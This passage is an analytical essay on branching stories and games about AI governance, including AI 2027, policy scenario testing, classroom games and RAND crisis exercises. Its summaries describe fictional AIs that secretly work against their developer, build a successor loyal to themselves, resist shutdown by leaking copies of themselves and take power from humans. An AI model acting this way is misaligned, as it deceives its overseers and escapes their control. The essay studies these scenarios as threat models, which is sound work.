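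Variables solve this problem. A variable is a number or label that the program stores and checks later. Suppose a story tracks the army's loyalty to the president, the public's trust in the courts and the company's control of its own model, each at one of four levels. The story then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states, however many choices the reader faces. The author rarely has to write 64 versions of a scene. If each variable changes one paragraph, the author can cover every combination by writing four versions of each of three paragraphs, or 12 in total. The author needs extra text only where variables affect each other, for example if a court ruling sways the army only when the public trusts the courts.

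The drawback is that the program keeps no record of how the reader reached a state. With ten two-way choices, 1,024 paths lead to at most 64 states, so an average of at least 16 paths lead to each one. If bribing the judge and persuading her change the same variable by the same amount, the story cannot later have a journalist expose the bribe. An author who wants corruption to affect later events has to track it in a separate variable.

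### A three-choice story

An invented story can use the situation from the example game, with the reader as the defence minister. The minister makes a good main character because the president needs her cooperation at the start and may not need it by the end.

In the first scene, the president orders soldiers into the leading company's data centres. The company has sued, and the court will rule in three months. The minister can pass the order on now or hold it until the ruling.

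A foreign crisis then begins, and the generals ask her to replace the army's command staff with an AI system that reacts in seconds and always obeys the president. She can approve the system or keep the human staff.

In the last scene, the court declares the seizure illegal, and the president orders the army to hold the data centres anyway, or to take them if it hasn't yet. The minister can pass on this order or refuse. Human staff always do what she tells them, which keeps the story short.

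| The army's command staff | The minister's last choice | Who controls the model at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Passes on the order | The government |
| AI | Refuses | The government, which dismisses her |
| Human | Passes on the order | The government |
| Human | Refuses | The company, but the government has a copy if its soldiers went in early |

Three two-way choices make eight paths, and the story would need 15 passages if its branches never rejoined. Because the branches rejoin here, the author can write three scenes and four endings, with a few paragraphs that vary with the minister's earlier choices.

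The reader's refusal is the most dramatic moment, but it succeeds only if she kept the human staff. If she approved the AI system to protect the country and later defies the president, he no longer needs her. This is Forethought's argument about rulers and soldiers, except that here the reader gave the power away. The second choice has to be tempting. If the generals are obvious villains, readers will turn them down because they can tell what the author wants.

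The government wins on six of the eight paths, but this doesn't mean it has a 75 percent chance of winning, even in the story. Readers don't choose at random, and the author could change the count by adding a scene in which the minister leaks the order to the press.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known branching story about AI, has only one choice, so it needs no variables. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which leads American AI. By September 2027, its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and in October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government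 officials.

The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. It votes 6–4 to slow down if the reader picks the "slowdown" ending and 6–4 to continue if the reader picks "race", so the future of humanity depends on how two members vote.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gains authority without a coup. It gives officials excellent advice, does small favours and mostly follows the rules, and people keep granting it more power. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

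In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI eventually holds all the power, but people lose control long before the killing starts. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month when they had a plausible chance of keeping it. Presidents and managers stay in their jobs for another two years, doing work that no longer matters. A story can show this gap between holding office and holding power particularly well, because the reader knows what the AI Agent-5 is doing and the officials don't.

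In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses an emergency law to effectively close the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials then controls AI far more capable than any person. China's government later falls in a bloodless coup that AIs on both sides had planned for years. Other countries join a world government that is obviously under American control.

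The committee has some internal checks. All members must approve changes to the AI's written goals, and each can read the others' conversations with it, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against a colleague. During the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly because some members might otherwise tell the press. These rules mainly protect the members from each other, while the public has to rely on the committee being divided or on some members having a conscience.

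AI 2027 acknowledges this problem. Near the end it describes two plausible answers to the question of who rules the future. The committee might gradually give its power back to Congress and the public, or it might keep that power forever. The reader can't choose between them. For a story about governance, this would be the more interesting fork, and it could come much earlier. In September 2028, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. An author could easily turn that exchange into a choice for the reader.

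Readers disagree about how happy the ending is. The writers present it as the more hopeful of the two, but in their summary of *AI 2027* they call its last part "OpenBrain Committee takeover". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" is too strong, since the story leaves open whether the committee gives up its power.

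### What two endings leave out

The writers produced the race and slowdown endings in different ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. For the race ending they repeatedly asked what would most plausibly happen next, while for the slowdown ending they asked what would most likely leave people in control. They say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about making AI safe, so a reader who concludes from it that slowing down leads to a good future is relying partly on those assumptions. The writers prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. At least one reader asked for a good ending built from actions the writers would recommend.

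In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to imagine the future of AI, Avin (2024) borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for discussions that slide towards either utopia or catastrophe and ignore everything in between. The two endings of *AI 2027* fit this description quite well. Neither allows for a future in which AI makes a few companies very rich, weakens some courts and leaves most governments in place. The writers did explore many other branches while working on the story, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives.

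In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the race ending for a different reason. He argues that the story gives AI superpowers to only one side. If technology is advanced enough to produce those biological weapons, people should have far better defences too. He therefore wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending learns how to make AI loyal. This is a good answer for that ending, but it works less well for the slowdown ending, in which people learn how to make AI loyal and then give the solution to one committee.

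A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds something close to a third branch to *AI 2027*. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Before the President orders the shutdown, Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Later it leaks itself across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. In this version, deciding to slow down doesn't settle who controls the AI, because the people who made that decision no longer have the only copy.

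The writer keeps the same timetable so that readers can see the effect of the two changes. But separating their effects would require two more stories, one with close rivals and an obedient Agent-4, and one with distant rivals and a rebellious Agent-4. Even then, the comparison would show only how the writer thinks the changes work.

### Writing a story to test a policy

Writing a story can also test a policy proposal before anyone spends money on it. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, ask people who propose a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. After each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor could still do better by acting differently.

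Some proposals fail quickly when a writer tries to turn them into a story. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to describe who would do what, and may find that the phrase had no plan behind it. "Beat China" holds up a little longer. Suppose America builds AGI first and China starts a crash programme to catch up within a year. The writer then has to say what America does with that year, which could be anything from sabotage to nothing.

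Other proposals miss the main problem. In the world of *AI 2027*, a law that makes companies pay for the harm their AI causes might prevent some reckless products. But it does little to help the committee in October 2027, when it must risk either losing control of Agent-4 or losing the race. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that such a law could be useful as part of a larger package, or in a future where criminals misusing AI are the main danger.

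The method also changed their plans. In a scenario they were writing, the United States and China were supposed to agree to a pause, but much of the technology needed to check that both sides had stopped didn't exist yet. They went back and added an urgent programme to develop it, which then became a priority in their actual policy advice.

The same test can improve a rule for the invented country in the example game. Suppose the proposed rule is that a court must approve any government takeover of an AI company. In the first draft of the story, the president orders a seizure, the company sues, and a judge stops him three months later. The writer then asks what the president does during those three months. He can copy the model and start replacing soldiers with AI, so he may be able to ignore the ruling when it comes. The rule needs a second part, such as an automatic freeze on copying the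 model and replacing soldiers from the day the company sues. The president might then try to prevent the lawsuit, for example by arresting the company's chief executive, so the law should also let somebody else bring the case.

A proposal that passes may still not be good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. You wouldn't hire a firm just because it had a blueprint, but you would be right to reject one that didn't. The test is weaker because the person writing the scenario usually wants the policy to succeed. Having an opponent of the policy write the president's moves would help, and would bring the method close to a two-player game.

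In 2026 the AI Futures Project used the method on a much larger scale in *AI 2040*, which describes what the team thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the world uses the extra time to make AI safe and spread its benefits and power widely, while keeping the process reversible.

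The hardest part is getting governments to make the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending good policies even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reasonable approach to giving advice, but it makes the scenario more useful for testing how a deal might work than whether governments would sign one.

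### How rules make an argument

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, argued in *Persuasive Games* (2007) that designers can also make an argument through a game's rules. He called this "procedural rhetoric", meaning persuasion through rules and the player's interaction with them, instead of through words or pictures. One of his examples is a satirical game in which the player manages McDonald's, from the cattle pastures to the boardroom. Players can see that the fast-food business encourages bad behaviour without being told, because it is very hard to stay profitable while managing the company decently.

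The argument in a game about power can be found in what the player is rewarded for and what the player can never do. Both are easy to see in *Universal Paperclips*, which Frank Lantz released in 2017. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, and the number of paperclips is the main score. At first the AI runs a small business, buying wire and setting prices. As it succeeds, people give it "trust", which it spends on processors and memory. It can earn more trust by bringing about world peace and by curing diseases, with a cure for baldness earning twice as much as a cure for cancer.

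With enough trust, the AI can release drones that hypnotise humanity. Customers, prices and trust then disappear from the game, and the player turns the Earth, and eventually the universe, into paperclips. Avin describes the game as a way to experience a thought experiment about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a silly one.

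The rules also amount to an argument about power. The AI helps people only while it needs their permission. Players abandon humanity themselves, often without hostility, because releasing the drones is the next way to make more paperclips. The game helps players understand how an indifferent AI could take over. But nobody in the game can take back trust that the AI hasn't yet spent, and no court or regulator ever inspects the AI, so players can't find out whether anyone could stop it.

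*Deus Ex*, a computer game from 2000, has more to offer on who should rule. Its hero, a government agent, discovers a conspiracy to control the world through its communications network. In the last level, the player chooses between three endings:

- The hero joins the Illuminati, a secret society that wants to go back to governing quietly from behind the scenes.
- He merges with Helios, an AI that wants to rule the world wisely and directly.
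- He destroys the communications hub, which ends global control but also plunges the world into a new dark age.

The first ending gives power to a small elite, the second to a combination of man and machine, and the third to scattered local communities. Characters argue for each one, and none is obviously correct. All three remain available in the last level whatever the player has done before, whether they spared every enemy or killed them all. The game therefore separates the final decision from the player's moral character.

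The rules also imply an argument that no character states. In every ending, one armed man in the right building chooses a political system for the whole world. He can't hold a vote or hand the decision to a parliament. A player may destroy the hub because they think nobody should have so much power, but they have to use that power to do it. An author who wanted the rules to support the third ending could require the agreement of several cities that the player might have helped or harmed earlier.

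### Two recent games about AI governance

*The Choice Before Us* is a browser game that applies these ideas to an AI laboratory. Nick writes in *A browser game about AI safety* that he made it for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The player starts with a small laboratory and soon has a rival. The rival steals resources if the player builds too slowly, but everyone loses if the player builds quickly without enough work on safety.

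Later, the player can support or oppose a safety framework for AI. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. By then the world depends on the player's medicines and materials, so the laboratory has to keep improving. The game focuses on winning with "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them.

The rules of Nick's game are more hopeful than those of *Universal Paperclips*. Regulation works, careful developers can win, and AI can do a great deal of good without running everything. The game's treatment of power is less careful. Once the regulator has closed the rival, the world can't do without what the player's laboratory supplies. A similar concentration of power in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* raises the question of who rules the future, but the main challenge in Nick's game is to serve humanity without destroying it. A designer could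 let the player choose between keeping this position and licensing the technology to competitors, and give licensing a drawback.

Nick chose fun over accuracy where the two conflicted, and he says the game isn't a simulation. One of his best ideas was to make the buttons and menus misbehave as the AI grows more powerful. Players lose some control over the game itself, which is more unsettling than reading that the AI is misaligned.

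*AI Governance Strategy Builder*, called *AI Governance Strategy Game* on its own screens, puts the player in charge of the whole world's response to AI. Jack Stennett made it by sorting policy ideas into four categories, then using an AI coding tool to turn the list into a game. The player first decides how dangerous the world is and how committed its leaders are, then chooses a general strategy, institutions, laws and technical controls, and finally sees whether humanity survives. Choices use up political capital and money, and one player reported using all of their political capital and spending $124 billion.

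The game clearly shows what the options are and which ones fit together. The player can start from a ready-made outlook, such as "Yudkowsky mode", for people who expect AI to kill everyone and would probably support a global ban, or "LeCun mode", for those who would leave AI mostly alone. Because the player chooses the level of danger, the game also makes clear that the right policy depends on an assumption people disagree about.

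However, the game is seriously flawed as an argument about power because it treats political capital as a budget that the player spends. Once the player has enough to create an international agency, nobody can refuse to join it, cheat or take it over. The player already has the worldwide authority that real governments would have to negotiate for years to create. Stennett admits that the game captures none of the real challenges of AI governance. He suggests a version that follows the player's decisions month by month through an AI race, which would help if other countries could respond between months.

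Small games like these also have trouble keeping players until the end. *Project Basilisk* (2026), a story-based game about building an AI laboratory, recorded 1,901 plays totaling 1,658 hours on the game site galaxy.click. The average play lasted 52 minutes, while the developer estimates that even an efficient run takes about 100 minutes. Some people may have finished over several sessions, but many probably never saw an ending. If a game's point about power appears only in its ending, a large share of players will miss it.

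### Can an invented event be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people shouldn't use stories like these as evidence at all. When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He thinks this is a mistake even when nobody believes the films are true, because people still treat a film as if it had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and ask whether it will happen here.

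Avin argues that storytellers need different things from forecasters. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he points out that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because it would be dull to watch. He adds that writers need to earn a living from their audience, and that they tend to give AI a body, which draws attention away from networks and algorithms. Few critics judge writers by whether their stories helped anyone prepare for the future.

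The second part of the argument applies even to writers with no interest in entertaining people. A storyteller has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can give a probability for each of three. Each further detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a story has ten important steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 11 percent.

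*AI 2027* shows how hard this problem is to avoid. Its authors made forecasts with probabilities, but the story needed a date. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. A second ending doesn't solve the problem, because readers may conclude that the future has to match one of the two.

Yudkowsky also objects that a story makes us consider one possibility before we have any reason to pick it out. He measures the evidence needed to pick one out in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a prediction is so detailed that it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, it takes 98 bits to narrow them down to four. Finding those four therefore takes nearly all the evidence, and someone who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. He thinks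 the worst effect is that other people's inventions stop us from imagining anything ourselves.

The argument is convincing about probability. A story in which an AI committee seizes power is no reason to think this is more likely to happen. But writing a story can also expose gaps in a plan. When Turner and Kokotajlo tried to write about a pause, they found that their plan depended on technology that didn't exist. That discovery is useful even if the scenario is unlikely, and anyone can check it without believing the rest of the story.

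A story can also show how something might happen. Someone who believes that AI could take power only by force can read the race ending of *AI 2027* and see a route they had overlooked, in which an AI gives good advice and officials grow dependent on it. Evidence about whether real officials would become so dependent has to come from studies of real officials and real AI systems.

Details can help critics too. Buterin could object to one side having all the powerful AI because the race ending described the attack and who had the means to carry it out. If *AI 2027* had said only that "advanced AI may threaten humanity", he would have had much less to disagree with. Details about the scenario's early years can also be checked against events. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027*, which he helped write, with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.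 This is some evidence that the scenario was based on an understanding of AI's near future, but it is little evidence of how a committee would behave in 2028. *AI 2027* itself describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones.

Yudkowsky leaves some room for this view. He accepts that an author's choice can give some evidence of what the author expects, as long as we don't treat the character's experience as fact. A story by someone who knows a ministry well may be worth reading for the same reason as an interview with them.

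Interactive works have an advantage here, because the author can let readers change an assumption and see the effect. In the story about the defence minister, the government wins on six of the eight paths. On the last page, the author could show readers the table of results and let them change one rule, so that the army's AI puts the law above the president's orders. The AI would then follow the court's ruling whatever the minister did, and the government would win on only two paths.

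## Teaching with games and measuring what students learn

A textbook can explain in a sentence that a court must wait for somebody to sue, but the student who plays the judge in the example game experiences that wait. She has to watch soldiers enter the data centres while the chief executive decides whether a lawsuit is worth the risk, and she learns how much a court depends on people outside it.

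### What to play and what to explain

Games are good for teaching how institutions constrain each other and how early choices limit later ones. If the student who leads the legislature waits one turn before proposing a law, the president will have given AI staff to three state bodies by the time the law takes effect, and under the basic rules no court ruling can then stop him. The student may have a sensible reason for waiting, such as wanting to hear the engineers testify first.

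Players also learn that incentives can override good intentions. The chief executive may begin the game determined never to build a model with a hidden loyalty. Once he expects the president to seize the company, he has a respectable reason to build one, because a model that secretly obeys him can't help the president dismiss the courts. But by building it he concentrates power in himself to stop the president from doing the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think many of their players learned humility about planning in this way, when other people, pursuing their own aims, ruined strategies that had looked good.

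Lectures are better than games for teaching facts. In 20 minutes a lecturer can explain what emergency powers are, how often courts have stopped governments from using them, and why experts disagree about the speed of AI progress. A game takes hours to cover one crisis in one country, and players can draw the wrong lesson from a dice roll. A student playing a president who seizes power on a 42 percent chance of success may leave convinced that seizures are easy. A lecturer would correct that mistake at once, but a facilitator may not hear about it until the debrief, if at all.

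### A lesson in two sessions

The example game needs eight players, a facilitator and a note-taker, so a class of 30 can play at three tables. This plan uses two sessions of two hours, a week apart.

| Stage | Minutes | What the class does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | About 90 | Read the argument for AI-enabled coups, one article by someone who expects slow progress, and a role sheet |
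| First session | 10 | Take a test |
| | 20 | Hear a lecture on emergency powers and how AI could replace state employees |
| | 25 | Learn the rules and play a practice round |
| | 60 | Play turns one and two |
| | 5 | Write down who will control the company at the end, and why |
| Second session | 5 | Hear a summary of the situation |
| | 60 | Play turns three and four |
| | 45 | Debrief |
| | 10 | Take the test again |
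| The following week | – | Write 1,000 words on one check that worked, failed or went unused |

The debrief is 15 minutes shorter than usual, so the essay covers some of what students would otherwise discuss there. In it, students explain what happened to their chosen check, identify a rule that helped cause it, and describe evidence from outside the game that would show whether the rule is realistic. The teacher marks the reasoning and gives no marks for winning, because otherwise students will spend the week looking for loopholes. Students may negotiate between sessions if they send the note-taker a copy of every message.

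The class can also discuss how the results at the three tables compare. If the government takes the company at one table and fails at the other two, students can look for the decision or die roll that made the difference. They can see that their own table's ending was not the only one possible, though they can't treat the three results as a success rate.

Some students will know much more about AI than others. *AGI development role playing game* describes a home-made version of Intelligence Rising for 8 to 20 people, in which players and organisers are expected to have a basic understanding of AI development and its risks already. A teacher can't select students for this knowledge, and the reading will only partly close the gap. Making the best-informed students facilitators puts their knowledge to use and prevents them from winning every argument about what a model can do. They need to play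 the game once beforehand, and the teacher should check any ruling that could decide who controls the state.

The other roles can go to people who will find them slightly unfamiliar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that in Intelligence Rising, players with a technical background often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance or markets. A computer science student will therefore probably learn more as the leader of the legislature than as the engineers' representative. Unfamiliar roles make some of the acting less convincing, but that matters less in a lesson than in research.

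Dominant students are a different problem, because they may know no more than anyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who portray a role confidently also portray it accurately. The rules already help a little, since everyone writes down two actions and can offer only a limited number of reasons in a dispute. The teacher can add two silent minutes before each negotiation so that quieter students have time to plan. Making the most talkative student the judge may also help, because the judge has to wait for others to bring a case.

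### Simpler games at the US Army War College

Finding enough good facilitators is harder when hundreds of students take the same course. The US Army War College (2025) describes one attempt to solve this problem, a three-day classroom game called Pacific Strategy about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Earlier games in the college's course on China had strict rules and slow rulings, and their results were mixed, so a few seminars tried a simpler exercise in which instructors used a language model to help decide what happened.

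During their long preparation for the game, the students had spent a day designing strategies to counter China, written a paper on responding to an attack on American and Philippine ships, and planned the seizure of Taiwan from the Chinese side. The first day of the game covered a six-month crisis, the second two months of the invasion, and the third only 72 hours of fighting. Each turn, the teams briefed the instructors for half an hour and handed in a written plan, usually five to ten pages.

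The instructors gave the model both plans and the course material. It looked for conflicts between the plans, recommended an outcome and wrote a timeline of events. In large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses. The instructors had to correct some details the model invented, and sometimes changed an outcome so that students would face a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. The government's AI service kept freezing and losing information, so the groups switched to commercial models, often through instructors' personal subscriptions.

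In this first trial, nobody gave the model criteria for judging the plans. It compared how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they dealt with allies. These criteria happened to match the curriculum fairly well. They would need more attention in a class about power, because a model that rewards decisiveness will tend to favour the president over the legislature, and students may conclude that deliberation is a weakness. The teacher should therefore write the criteria and show them to the class before play.

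The War College's instructors called the game a success and were pleased that students could concentrate on planning instead of learning rules. The college hopes to make the game simple enough for 400 students in 24 seminars. The account shows that instructors could run the exercise and liked it, but it is much weaker evidence of what students learned, because it includes no test scores and no comparison with the older games. Students had also prepared so much beforehand that even a good test at the end couldn't have shown that their knowledge came from the game.

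### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have measured learning from games in other subjects, mostly with computer games. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (2011), by the psychologist Traci Sitzmann, combined the results of many such studies. Sitzmann found that people taught with these games scored 11 percent higher than comparison groups on factual knowledge, 14 percent higher on practical skills and 9 percent higher on later tests of what they remembered. Their confidence in their own ability was 20 percent higher.

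Sitzmann also found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the real benefits are probably smaller. The results also depended heavily on what the comparison group did. Games worked better as an addition to other teaching than as a replacement for it, and when the comparison group had also been doing something active, the people who played games learned less. A fair test would therefore compare a game about power with a lively discussion of a real constitutional crisis, since doing better than a dull lecture would show little.

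Wouters and colleagues reached a similar estimate in *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (2013). Average scores in the game groups were higher by 0.29 standard deviations for learning and 0.36 for retention. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. An advantage of 0.29 means that the average student in the game group would do better than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Players also learned more when they worked in groups and had several sessions, which supports spreading the example game over two weeks.

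Wouters and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for games in motivation, which is surprising because people often defend classroom games by saying that students enjoy them. On this evidence, the case that games help students learn is stronger than the case that games motivate them.

These results may not apply to role-play about politics, where the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *Do Role-Playing Simulations Generate Measurable and Meaningful Outcomes?* (Raymond 2010) found that students in an introductory international relations course who took part in a role-playing simulation did not do significantly better in exams than students who didn't. The exams may have missed what the simulation taught, since a student can learn why treaties fail and still forget when one was signed. A teacher who believes this should write a test of what the simulation is meant to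 teach before students play, and accept the result even if it shows no benefit.

### What players learn from games about AI

The best-known claim about AI games comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who say that Intelligence Rising can greatly change players' beliefs. They think playing made transformative AI seem possible to people who might otherwise have found it too speculative to discuss at work. They present this as an impression from talking to players during and just after games. Players are likely to be polite at that point, and those whose views didn't change have less reason to stay and talk.

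Better evidence may exist, since CSER says it evaluated the exercises by surveying participants before and after play, and it promised academic papers "shortly". Lara Mani and colleagues were preparing an evaluation, but it doesn't appear to have come out by October 2026. Until it does, nobody outside the project can tell how large the changes were or how long they lasted.

*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) tested a party game about how generative AI behaves, with ten groups of three players. The researchers surveyed players about subjects such as bias before and after six seven-minute rounds, and classified their understanding as accurate, flawed or absent. These categories are more informative than a single score because they distinguish players who came to understand a subject from those who went from no understanding to a mistaken one.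 However, every group played the game, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the questions in the first survey.

Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler study design for ClimarisQ, a climate game for the web and mobile phones, giving players a questionnaire only after play. Players can report whether they enjoyed the game and think they learned from it, but without answers from before play, researchers can't measure how much their knowledge changed.

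Even a survey before and after play can overstate a game's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event that did not include a game. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. If a facilitator saw the same rise after a role-play, an evening of talks might have raised the estimate just as much.

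### Teaching or persuading

At the Harvard event, the share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent. That is a better result for persuasion than for teaching, because those figures don't show that people could explain their new estimates any better than their old ones.

Games about AI raise this worry more sharply, because their designers already have a view about AI and choose which dangers appear and how quickly. CSER says one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible." Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. When players reach that conclusion, the game has had its intended effect, but that isn't evidence that they are right.

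The makers could reasonably reply that every teacher selects material, and that their timeline later proved fairly accurate. But a player who is losing to a fast technology track is too busy catching up to ask where a number came from, as a student could in a lecture. And a student who believes something true because a game frightened her couldn't defend that belief against someone using a different game to argue otherwise.

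The simplest remedy is to disclose the assumptions before play so students can watch for their effects. In the example game, a half-page sheet lists them: AI can replace the staff of a whole state body in three months, the five bodies decide independently, and each body staffed by humans has a 20 percent chance of obeying the president after a court has ruled against him. Before the first turn, students mark the assumptions they doubt, and they return to them in the essay.

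Students can then change one assumption. For example, a student who thinks officials are more obedient might raise the 20 percent to 40, while still assuming that the president needs three of the five bodies and that AI staff always obey him.

| Bodies with AI staff | Seizure succeeds if 20% of human bodies obey | Seizure succeeds if 40% obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 32% |
| 1 | 18% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 78% |
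| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Without a court ruling, a president with two automated bodies succeeds 88 percent of the time. A ruling cuts this almost in half in the original game, but only modestly with the student's number. She has found that the effect of court rulings in the game depends heavily on a figure the designers invented. She can now look for evidence of how officials have behaved after real rulings, which would make a better essay than retelling the game.

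Replaying the game under different rules takes longer but shows how people adapt. One table could play a version in which the president can automate a body only every six months, to see whether the legislature uses the extra time. Students can also design a rival version. In *AGI development role playing game*, the organisers write the goals, resources and weaknesses for four groups of players, and a class could write its own set in an afternoon. A student who expects AI to strengthen courts, for example by helping judges decide cases within days, would have to turn that belief into a rule that others could challenge.

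### A test with a comparison class

To find out what the game adds, the teacher needs a second class that spends the same four hours on the same subject without playing. That class should have the same reading and lecture, then discuss a real case in which a government tried to take over a company. Ideally, one person teaches both classes and assigns students to them by coin toss, because students who like arguing about politics would probably choose the game if given the choice.

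The test should measure enjoyment, knowledge, attitudes and lasting change separately. A rating at the end is enough to measure enjoyment. The knowledge questions should have better and worse answers, and one should cover a crisis that neither class has studied, such as a government's attempt to control a national telephone network. Attitudes can be measured with a question that has no correct answer yet, such as "How likely is it that some government will use AI to seize power by 2040?" To measure lasting change, the teacher repeats the knowledge and attitude questions six weeks later. The results below, for two classes of 30 students, are invented.

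| Measure | Game: before, after, six weeks later | Discussion: before, after, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | –, 8.5, – | –, 6.5, – |
| Knowledge, out of 20 | 8, 13, 12 | 8, 12, 10 |
| Estimated chance of a seizure of power | 20%, 40%, 30% | 20%, 25%, 24% |

The game class gained five points of knowledge and the discussion class gained four, so the game added only one point over discussion. Six weeks later the difference had grown to two points, because the players forgot less. Attitudes changed more than knowledge did. The game class doubled its estimate of the danger, but half of that increase was gone within six weeks. A teacher who tested only the players, and only on the last day, would have overstated both the game's effect on knowledge and the lasting change in their views.

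Even the one-point advantage is uncertain. If the standard deviation of students' gains is four points, the effect size is 0.25, close to what Wouters and colleagues found. But with 30 students in each class, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the game might have helped by three points or done slightly worse than the discussion. A study would need almost 190 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.29. It would need even more because students at the same table share the same events, so their scores aren't fully independent. Several universities could reach that number together by using the same game and test.

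The attitude question needs a follow-up, "What would make you lower your estimate?" If most of the discussion class can answer it but most of the game class can't, the game has changed more minds but explained less, and the teacher should spend more of the debrief on the rules before using it again. If the players can name the assumptions that frightened them, their higher estimate is less worrying. After the six-week test, the discussion class can play too, ideally with slower AI progress. If its estimate falls after playing, whereas the first class's rose, the designers' choice of speed is probably influencing opinions more than the students' own reasoning is.

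## Preparing governments for AI crises

Government officials may have to handle a real AI crisis, and they play games about AI to find out beforehand what they would lack. RAND designed its "Day After" exercises for this purpose. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI could be so large and hard to foresee that the American government will probably make much of its policy in response to particular crises. It can still prepare plans and defences in advance if somebody works out which ones it will need.

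### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers ran the information warfare exercise six times between January and June, revising it as they went. The scenario was a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

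In the AI version, the facilitator usually plays the National Security Advisor and calls a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that the players represent. Players need no preparation. Each one speaks for an office, such as the Treasury, without having to imitate the person who runs it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today.

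An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn they get another briefing, and the new facts usually make matters worse. They respond again, then judge how good their first recommendation was. In some sessions they also "backcast", working back from the crisis to what somebody could have done earlier to prevent it or reduce the harm.

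A note-taker records the questions that decisions depended on, along with the capabilities and ready-made plans ("playbooks") that players wished they had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions. The analysts include needs that players only implied, so each finding is partly their interpretation. For example, if players argue for ten minutes about whether China is responsible for an attack, an analyst may record a need to trace attacks faster, even if nobody asked for that.

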